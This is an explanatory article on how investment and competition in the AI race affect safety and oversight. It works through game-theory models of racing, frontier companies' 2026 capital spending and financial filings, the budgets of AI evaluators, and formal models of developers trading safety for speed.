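# The AI race: how investment and competition affect safety and oversight

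## What an AI race is and why it might weaken safety

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states gain by reaching more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals. The most visible competitors are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States these are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (or xAI). In China they include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Investors and suppliers support these companies. Microsoft has long backed OpenAI, and in 2025 the software firm Oracle, the Japanese group SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX joined OpenAI in Stargate, a venture to build data centres. Governments also compete. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the White House stressed American leadership in an action plan of July 2025.

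Some of the companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as people. The stage beyond AGI is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks because he thought winning the AGI race required it.

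### Three contests under one name

Companies compete for markets. A company that enters a market early gains customers who find it costly to switch, and it secures scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. Rival companies may have offices in the same city and be subject to the same courts.

States compete for a technological lead. According to Abraham and colleagues, a leading state might gain influence over technical standards, access to new markets and strategic leverage. Governments pursue these with export controls, investment restrictions and industrial policy. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from the University of Pennsylvania, describes the US–China contest over AGI as likely to intensify. But a state can want a general lead without wanting to race to superintelligence. In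 *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) thought a general lead was still the dominant aim in Washington at the time, even though a congressional commission had just recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

Armed forces compete for military AI, such as drones and software that picks out targets. This contest includes arms races in the ordinary sense, in which states build up their militaries in response to each other. Politicians and journalists apply the phrase to all three contests, though some scholars object. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory problems for testing AI models, includes a scenario about a defence minister whose laboratories already fly prototype strike drones that can kill without human confirmation. The country's parliament and public fear that it will either fall behind militarily or unleash technology it cannot control.

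The contests reinforce one another, and an argument about one can easily become an argument about another. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies' choices, and so treat the commercial contest as part of the national one. That assumption fits a state project better than it fits private firms that are each other's fiercest rivals. Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) days after several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace. They instead model two profit-maximising firms, and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. The distinction also matters for remedies, because the threat of a customer's lawsuit can deter a company but will do little to deter a foreign military.

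### The claim, link by link

The main argument that an AI race weakens safety combines three claims. The first is that money and rivalry increase the reward for developing AI quickly. The second is that moving faster leaves less time and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) for safety work, which means research, testing and safeguards meant to keep a system from causing harm. The third is that oversight, the checking of developers by people outside the development team, moves more slowly than either the money or the technology. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

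The reward for speed depends on how much better it is to come first than second. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe the usual advantages of entering a market early but concede that late entrants often do better. A follower can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to settle. If this holds for AI, speed is worth less and the argument that a race weakens safety is less convincing. The three also doubt that a race needs a finish line. Companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and the pressure remains as long as the gaps between them are small. Financial records can partly test the link between reward and speed because they show what investors pay for a place near the front, but they cannot show what developers would have done without rivals.

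Pressure to move fast weakens safety through companies' budgets. A profit-seeking company spends on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. When rivals close in, a dollar spent on speed earns more, so the company stops spending on safety sooner. If it then trims its testing to gain a month, its rivals can expect to place lower in the race, which gives them a reason to trim their own. Askell and colleagues take this "race to the bottom" from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each competitor lowers its standard because others have lowered theirs or may do so. In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth the trouble. Investors can add to the pressure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, notes that a company may sincerely want to put safety first and still have shareholders who want it to cut corners.

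This argument assumes that safety work and speed draw on the same resources, and that safety work adds less to speed than other uses of those resources would. The trade-off is smaller where a safeguard also makes the product work better. Formal models can show whether the conclusion follows from such assumptions. Experiments can show whether people, or AI models, cut safety under pressure in a game whose payoffs the experimenter chose. Only the conduct of real companies shows what happens when real money is at stake, and it is hard to separate the effects of rivalry on that conduct from those of bad judgement or overconfidence.

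In 2019, Askell and colleagues gave several reasons to expect oversight to lag. Regulators need a detailed grasp of the technology. Nobody could measure a particular system's expected harm well, including its developers. AI companies can also move to another country, so strict rules in one country may lead governments to compete by offering more lenient ones. Oversight can also be reversed. A 2023 US order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the requirement disappeared with a change of administration. The evidence for this link comes from comparing statutes, agency budgets and audit records with the dates when new systems appeared.

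Two kinds of evidence from outside the chain are also relevant. Studies of political language examine whether talk of a race helps create the pressure it describes. Strategic arguments and the history of arms races bear on whether a state should race even if every link in the chain holds, because losing might be worse.

### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two standard ways of describing the race. Abraham and colleagues fit both into one model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still arrives first with probability *x*, below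 one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

In this illustration, *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is one quarter and *c* is 1. The first number in each cell is Country 1's expected payoff.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Country 1 does better by accelerating whether Country 2 holds back (a payoff of 7 rather than 6) or accelerates (5 rather than 3). The same is true for Country 2, so both accelerate and get 5 each, even though each would get 6 if both held back.

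If the shared cost rises from 1 to 3, every cell except the top left loses 2 points. A country that accelerates alone now gets 5, less than the 6 it would get by holding back, so holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back. Accelerating is still the best reply to a rival that accelerates (3 against 1). This makes it a coordination game, in which the countries can end up either both holding back or both accelerating. In general, a country gains by accelerating alone only if its extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the value of coming first, is greater than the shared cost, or (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. With these numbers, the shared cost must be below 2 for that to hold.

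Which game this is determines how the countries can avoid a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a country would gain by racing even if it knew for certain that its rival would hold back. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties, or the countries have to meet repeatedly so that cheating now lowers a country's later payoffs. In the coordination game, a country only needs to be confident enough that its rival will hold back. Askell and colleagues write that a company should hold back when, given how likely the other side is to do the same, the expected payoff of restraint exceeds that of racing. In the example with a cost of 3, a country should hold back once it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will.

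Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a coordination game, which they call a "trust dilemma". If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, then rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds, a loss of control would threaten the state that built it, and whoever ran the system at home could override a democracy. A state that recognized these risks would prefer that nobody build it. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, which is why they think that checks on compliance could work even if they were far from perfect.

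The gap between two-thirds and one-ninth comes entirely from the payoffs, which nobody has measured. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its system at 10 percent, and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20 percent. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the risk alike, but they list this among their model's limits, since governments may judge it differently. If one government believes the shared cost is 1 and the other believes it is 3, the first will race whatever happens, and the second, knowing that, will race too.

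An AI race may not be a dilemma at all. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two who both develop safely earn only 1 each. Without the danger, racing is better for both players. Mutual safety earns more only when constant unsafe play carries a risk of ruin above about 13 percent. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once a model of the race includes cumulative shared risks. So the disagreement over which game describes AI is mostly about how dangerous fast development is, and the answer may differ from one decision to the next. *GT-HarmBench*, for example, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag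 hunt, which is a coordination game.

States also face a security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, others cannot be sure it will not attack, so they arm too, and all may end up less safe. The dilemma is worst when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike, and Katzke and Futerman consider the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI nearly indistinguishable.

### The case that rivalry helps

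Competition usually improves products, and safety is part of what customers buy. A bank or hospital that can choose among several suppliers has good reason to avoid one whose system leaks records or invents dosages. Insurers can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Courts award damages, regulators impose fines, and a bad accident can ruin a company's reputation. On this view, companies compete to be visibly safer than each other, so the race improves safety.

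Askell and colleagues take much of this seriously. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not all race to the bottom. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies pay for their own failures. Competition can therefore coexist with safety when someone has raised the minimum standard. Jackson (2026) makes a related argument about states in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, that managing risk should be central to a strategy for competing.

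The same pressures may not apply to AI. Customers can hardly judge the safety of a system that its own makers do not fully understand. Many harms fall on people who never bought the product. The largest harms might exceed what any company or insurer could pay, and because a company can lose no more than it owns, it has little financial reason to care about damage beyond that amount. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) grants that safe AI may be somewhat profitable but warns that fierce competition can distort the calculation. It cites the concern in OpenAI's own Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The argument for a race to the top looks strongest for frequent, visible faults that annoy paying customers and weakest for rare disasters, because the market might get no signal until a disaster had happened.

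### What "overfunded" and "unsupervised" would mean

Critics often call the AI industry overfunded and unsupervised. Both words are judgements, and they need to be defined before evidence can support or contradict them.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race between two firms, the leading firm's capability can advance at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. At full speed, the leader's capability therefore advances faster than the threshold by 1 − *g*. Once capability is above the threshold, both firms face a chance of disaster per unit of time that never falls as the gap grows and may rise. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing capabilities stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

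AI development is overfunded, in this sense, if additional money widens the gap between what the systems can do and what people know how to make safe. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety progresses at a fixed speed. Defenders of the spending would dispute this, since large budgets also pay for safety researchers and the compute they use. Whether AI is overfunded therefore depends on whether the money speeds up both capabilities and safety or mainly capabilities, and not just on how much is spent.

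A developer is unsupervised to the extent that no competent outsider can both learn what its systems do in time to prevent harm and then delay or stop them. An auditor with full access but no power to halt a release provides only half of this supervision, as does a regulator with sweeping powers who learns about a system only from news reports. Timing matters because developers run their newest models internally before they sell them. Fudenberg and Koh find that when such capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a longer delay before deployment makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. An inspector who sees only released products also can't detect these capabilities before deployment.

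## How much money goes into AI, and how much into oversight

The largest sums in AI pay for chips and the data centres that house them. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are the biggest builders. Their combined capital spending was $410 billion in 2025, and after the first quarter of 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). By the end of October, the planned total was $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

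| Company | Spent, January–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $132bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $106bn | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $83.1bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $496.7bn | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

The plans come from Fitzgerald, and the nine-month figures come from a Turkish business article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Fitzgerald's total for the nine months is over $515 billion, probably because he counts some leased equipment as well as purchases. Both totals include some spending outside AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

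These companies used to cover their capital spending easily from profits. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they spent on capital projects, but that surplus fell to $1.3 billion in the same months of 2026. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45 billion more than their operations earned, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, plans to invest $88 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027.

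### What the developers earn and owe

Until October 2026, outsiders knew the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic mainly from leaks and company announcements. Anthropic then filed an S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares on an American exchange, which has to include audited annual accounts. Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, with operating losses of $551 million, $3 billion and $8.1 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

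The latest quarter's results are less certain because they are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Revenue rose to $17 billion from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. About $94 billion of that is an accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Investors had lent the company money that they could convert into shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose as the shares became more valuable, without any cash leaving the company.

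Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and a separate sale to chip and cloud companies brought the total to $107 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares it has promised to employees and others.

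OpenAI is still private, so the evidence for its figures is weaker. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* attributes the same numbers to the Wall Street Journal. Revenue of $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with the figure from unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Either sales jumped at the very end of September or "recurring revenue" includes something that quarterly revenue does not.

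The figures for OpenAI's valuation also come from unnamed sources. The company first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. By 6 November it had received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which repeats Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI was still trying to fill the round in early December, and *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) suggests that investors now compare it with Anthropic's published accounts.

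The figures for OpenAI's future spending are the least certain. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to lose about $115 billion in cash through 2029, but the company's plans have changed since then.

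### How the money becomes pressure for speed

A developer has to order compute long before it knows how much it can sell. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A developer that orders too much pays for chips that earn nothing, while one that orders too little has to turn customers away or buy at short notice. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices. Rijo (2026) attributes the loss to this purchase in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, although a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme was also large enough to turn a profit into a loss.

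By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. The largest shares go to Broadcom ($161 billion), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments. The payments run until 2045, but about $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

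Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $10 billion in the third quarter, or 59 percent of revenue. If the company spends $70 billion on compute over the next year, it would need about $118 billion in revenue to keep that share the same, roughly 75 percent more than it would earn in four quarters like the third. This estimate is rough because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash in September and has since raised about $100 billion more, so it could pay the coming year's bills even if growth stopped. But without growth, it would have trouble paying the more than $800 billion due after that.

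High valuations add to this pressure. Anthropic is valued at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI at about 31 times. Investors pay these prices because they expect each company to be much larger in a few years and still among the leaders. If a company falls behind, its next round of shares sells for less and its employees' shares lose value, which makes it harder to keep staff.

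Companies have to release new models constantly to stay near the front. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Companies lose the lead less often than models do, because some new leaders come from the company already in front. The 17 changes of lead described in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* include these cases. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and OpenAI's o1 replaced it three months later, so the company led for 194 days. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro also led in succession. Epoch counts a model as the new leader even if its improvement is too small to be statistically significant.

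A company that pauses development also risks losing customers to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. After a few months without progress, the company would be charging for something customers could get elsewhere for little more than the cost of running it.

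Anthropic describes some of this pressure in its own prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a commentator on AI, finds that the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The same prospectus warns that using AI to speed up its own research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work, as CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* reports. The warning is not a forecast, because lawyers use this part of a prospectus to list everything that could go wrong and so protect the company from lawsuits.

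Ordinary shareholders may have less influence over Anthropic's pace than is often assumed. The company's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a special share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. People who bought shares in November cannot vote to make the company move faster, though they can sell. A founder who wanted to slow down could ignore unhappy shareholders more easily than contracts with suppliers such as Broadcom.

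### The budgets of the people who check

Outside oversight receives far less money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025 and had more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allotted it up to $10 million in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The EU AI Office, which enforces the European rules for general-purpose models, reported more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them do other work, such as promoting the use of AI. METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, received about $17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. METR depends on such gifts because it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations.

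All these figures are one or two years older than the company accounts. Some of the budgets have probably grown since, but the growth would have to be enormous to change the comparison. The British institute's annual budget of £66 million is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Anthropic's $10 billion of compute in the third quarter is about $109 million a day, so it spends the equivalent of the institute's annual budget on compute in about 19 hours.

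That ratio is a poor measure of supervision. Much of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers, and nobody needs to inspect each of their conversations. Testing a model costs far less than training it, and inspectors in every industry cost a small fraction of what they inspect. Developers often give the institute free access to their models, and the British government lets it use public supercomputers. The £66 million includes neither. The ratio also doesn't reflect legal powers. The institute cannot see a model until its developer agrees to show it, and a budget ten times larger would not change that.

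A fairer test is whether evaluators can keep up with new models. Epoch's index covers 168 models released between January 2023 and June 2026, or about four a month. An institute that studies only the models that reach the top of the index still gets a new one about every seven weeks, and it needs specialists whom the developers also want to hire. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and earns more than $6.6 million in revenue for each of them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A civil service pay scale cannot compete with a company that earns that much. So governments may find the shortage of people harder to fix than the shortage of money.

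### How much of the developers' own money goes to safety

Developers almost certainly spend more on safety than all the outside bodies combined, but nobody outside the companies can say how much, because accounting rules do not require them to list safety spending separately. To take an invented figure, if Anthropic devoted 5 percent of its third-quarter compute spending to safety work, that would be $500 million in three months, nearly six times the British institute's annual budget. A real figure would also depend on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both less likely to cause harm and easier to sell, but a company that wants to look careful can count the whole cost as safety spending.

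In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team within a year, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received that share. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2 percent of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. This is weak evidence of spending on safety, because companies publish only some of their work and an article about safety may cost much more or less than one about capabilities. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

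Even a reliable percentage would not be enough to tell whether competition harms safety. If a company doubles its budget while safety's share falls from 10 percent to 8, it spends 60 percent more on safety. Whether its systems are safer depends on how much harder they have become to control, which can't be measured from a budget.

Rivalry is also hard to separate from the other reasons companies spend. A monopolist with eager customers would build data centres too, and might also test its products poorly. Financial records show that developers have made promises that are much easier to keep if progress stays fast. This supports the claim that investment pushes developers to move quickly, but not the claim that moving quickly weakens safety.

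### Is it a bubble?

Many investors think the industry has promised more than it can earn. The businesses that pay for the building, such as advertising and online shopping, are slowing down, partly because of AI. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports that Google made search less profitable by adding AI answers to keep users from leaving for chatbots. After the four big builders reported their third-quarter results, their combined market value fell by almost $900 billion. The Nasdaq, the American exchange where most large technology companies trade, had fallen more than 11 percent from early October by the time Anthropic joined it, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

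Sceptics also point out that much of the money circulates between AI companies and their suppliers. Alphabet owns more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares and bought more in November, when Broadcom, AMD, Nvidia and others also invested. Anthropic has promised $121 billion to Google and $161 billion to Broadcom. Each payment counts as revenue for a supplier, and the rising revenue then seems to justify building more. If investors lost confidence in one of these companies, the others would lose a customer or a source of funds at the same time.

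The argument against calling AI investment a bubble is that the companies have real customers, and that few past bubbles had comparable sales. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about seven times its revenue for all of 2025. It had more than 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, while Amazon's grew by 39 percent and Microsoft's Azure by 48 percent.

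But sales are evidence against the sceptics only if customers, not investors, are paying for the compute. Anthropic spent about $17.5 billion in the third quarter to earn $17 billion, so customers covered nearly all its running costs. OpenAI spent about $21 billion to earn $10 billion, and investors made up the rest. Anthropic's position may be weaker than it looks, because some of its revenue comes from other developers who use its models' answers to train their own, a practice it is trying to limit. The shares can be overpriced even if the technology is valuable. Anthropic's current revenue may be enough to show that demand is real, but it can't show that demand will cover commitments that last until 2045.

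A crash would at first slow the race. Developers could raise less money, order fewer chips and train fewer large models, which would give safety research and regulators time to catch up. They might not use that time, because a company in trouble cuts the spending it can cut fastest. It is easier to dismiss researchers whose work brings in no revenue this year, including many safety researchers, than to get out of a data centre lease. Microsoft gave a mild example of these priorities in October, when it offered voluntary departure to as many as 60,000 employees just after a quarter in which it had put $45 billion into capital projects. A developer close to running out of cash would also have more reason to release a model early, since each month of testing delays the revenue from it.

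A crash would affect the outside bodies differently. Non-profit evaluators depend on donors, some of whom hold their wealth in technology shares. Gifts from a successful AI company can be large, as the programme behind Anthropic's $2 billion charge shows, but they would shrink with the share price. Government institutes rely on public budgets, which do not fall automatically when technology shares do. For a year or two, the institutes might have fewer new models to test and could hire some of the people the developers had laid off.

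## Simple models of cutting safety to win

Researchers have used small mathematical models to study why competitors in a hurry might cut safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published in a journal in 2016, presents the model that Askell and colleagues drew on for the "race to the bottom". The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and several later models build on it.

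### Capability minus safety

Several teams, which may be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

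A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would lose its whole market to the winner has high enmity in this sense, even if its staff are friends with the winner's staff.

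Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. When *μ* is high, capability matters much more than dropping precautions. If *μ* is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point in a race where capabilities differ by several points. If *μ* is 0.1, dropping precautions can overcome any difference in capability.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. To win, the runner-up has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore gains by undercutting the leader when

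*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. If it tries to be safer, the runner-up undercuts it, the leader has to cut its own safety in reply, and this continues until it is back at Δ/*e*. This is the Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

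With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it wins or lets the leader win, so it has no reason to undercut the leader.

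Adding teams raises the risk even if the leader's preferences stay the same, because the expected gap between the top two teams shrinks. If *n* teams have random capabilities between 0 and *μ*, those capabilities divide the range into *n* + 1 intervals of equal average length, and the gap is one of them. It averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster averages 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If *e* is 0.5 instead, the averages are 42 percent and 67 percent.

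These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity and the scale on which a team can give up all its safety for one point of score is arbitrary. But the model does show that teams can end up taking large risks without being foolish or indifferent to disaster, even when every team would prefer a safe race.

### When more information makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams often act less safely when they know more about each other. They compare three cases, in which every team's capability is public, each team knows only its own, or no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In 2013 they thought the last case was close to reality, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

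A team that knows nothing has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

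For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know whether a rival is close behind has no particular reason to take extra risks. Making capabilities public is usually more dangerous than letting each team know only its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner emerges only if every team is weak, which becomes unlikely as *μ* grows. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however strong both of them are. The exception is the third row, where enmity and *μ* are both low. A leader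 that can see a gap of more than 0.5 can then be completely safe, while a team that knows only its own capability never can.

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. If luck also played a part, learning about rivals' capabilities would have two opposing effects. Teams that found they were level would have more reason to cut safety, since a small advantage might decide the race. A team that found it was far behind might give up, which would leave the leader with less reason to cut safety. Revealing capabilities would then be most dangerous among close rivals, and the frontier developers seem to be close, given how often the lead changes in Epoch AI's index.

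This is a weak argument for secrecy, though. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their model also leaves out regulators and auditors, who can't work without the information that makes the race more dangerous in the model.

Sharing research has a different effect from sharing news about it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers an ideal form of open source in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying, and each bears the full risk that its research adds. The developers then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real releases are late and incomplete, and Gan notes that foreign rivals can read them too.

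### When regulation helps and when it only slows things down

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes many rounds and in which cutting safety is sometimes the better choice for everyone. In each round a player chooses SAFE, which has a cost, or UNSAFE, which has none and moves the player *v* times as fast. The players share a small benefit each round in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize, and players who finish together split it. A player who is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*, and one who is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. The model represents oversight simply, as a chance in each round that an unsafe player is caught and loses that round's benefit.

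Each of 100 simulated players follows one of three rules: always play SAFE, always play UNSAFE, or start with SAFE and then copy the rival's last move. Successful rules spread because players tend to imitate others who earn more, rather than calculating their best move as Armstrong's teams do. Biologists also use this method, called evolutionary game theory, to study how behaviour spreads in a population.

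Suppose first that the race is short and the prize is far larger than anything the players earn along the way. Two players split the prize whether both play safe or both play unsafe, but unsafe players reach it *v* times as fast, so they earn more per round unless a setback wipes them out. Safe play is better for everyone if *p*, the chance of such a setback, is greater than 1 − 1/*v*.

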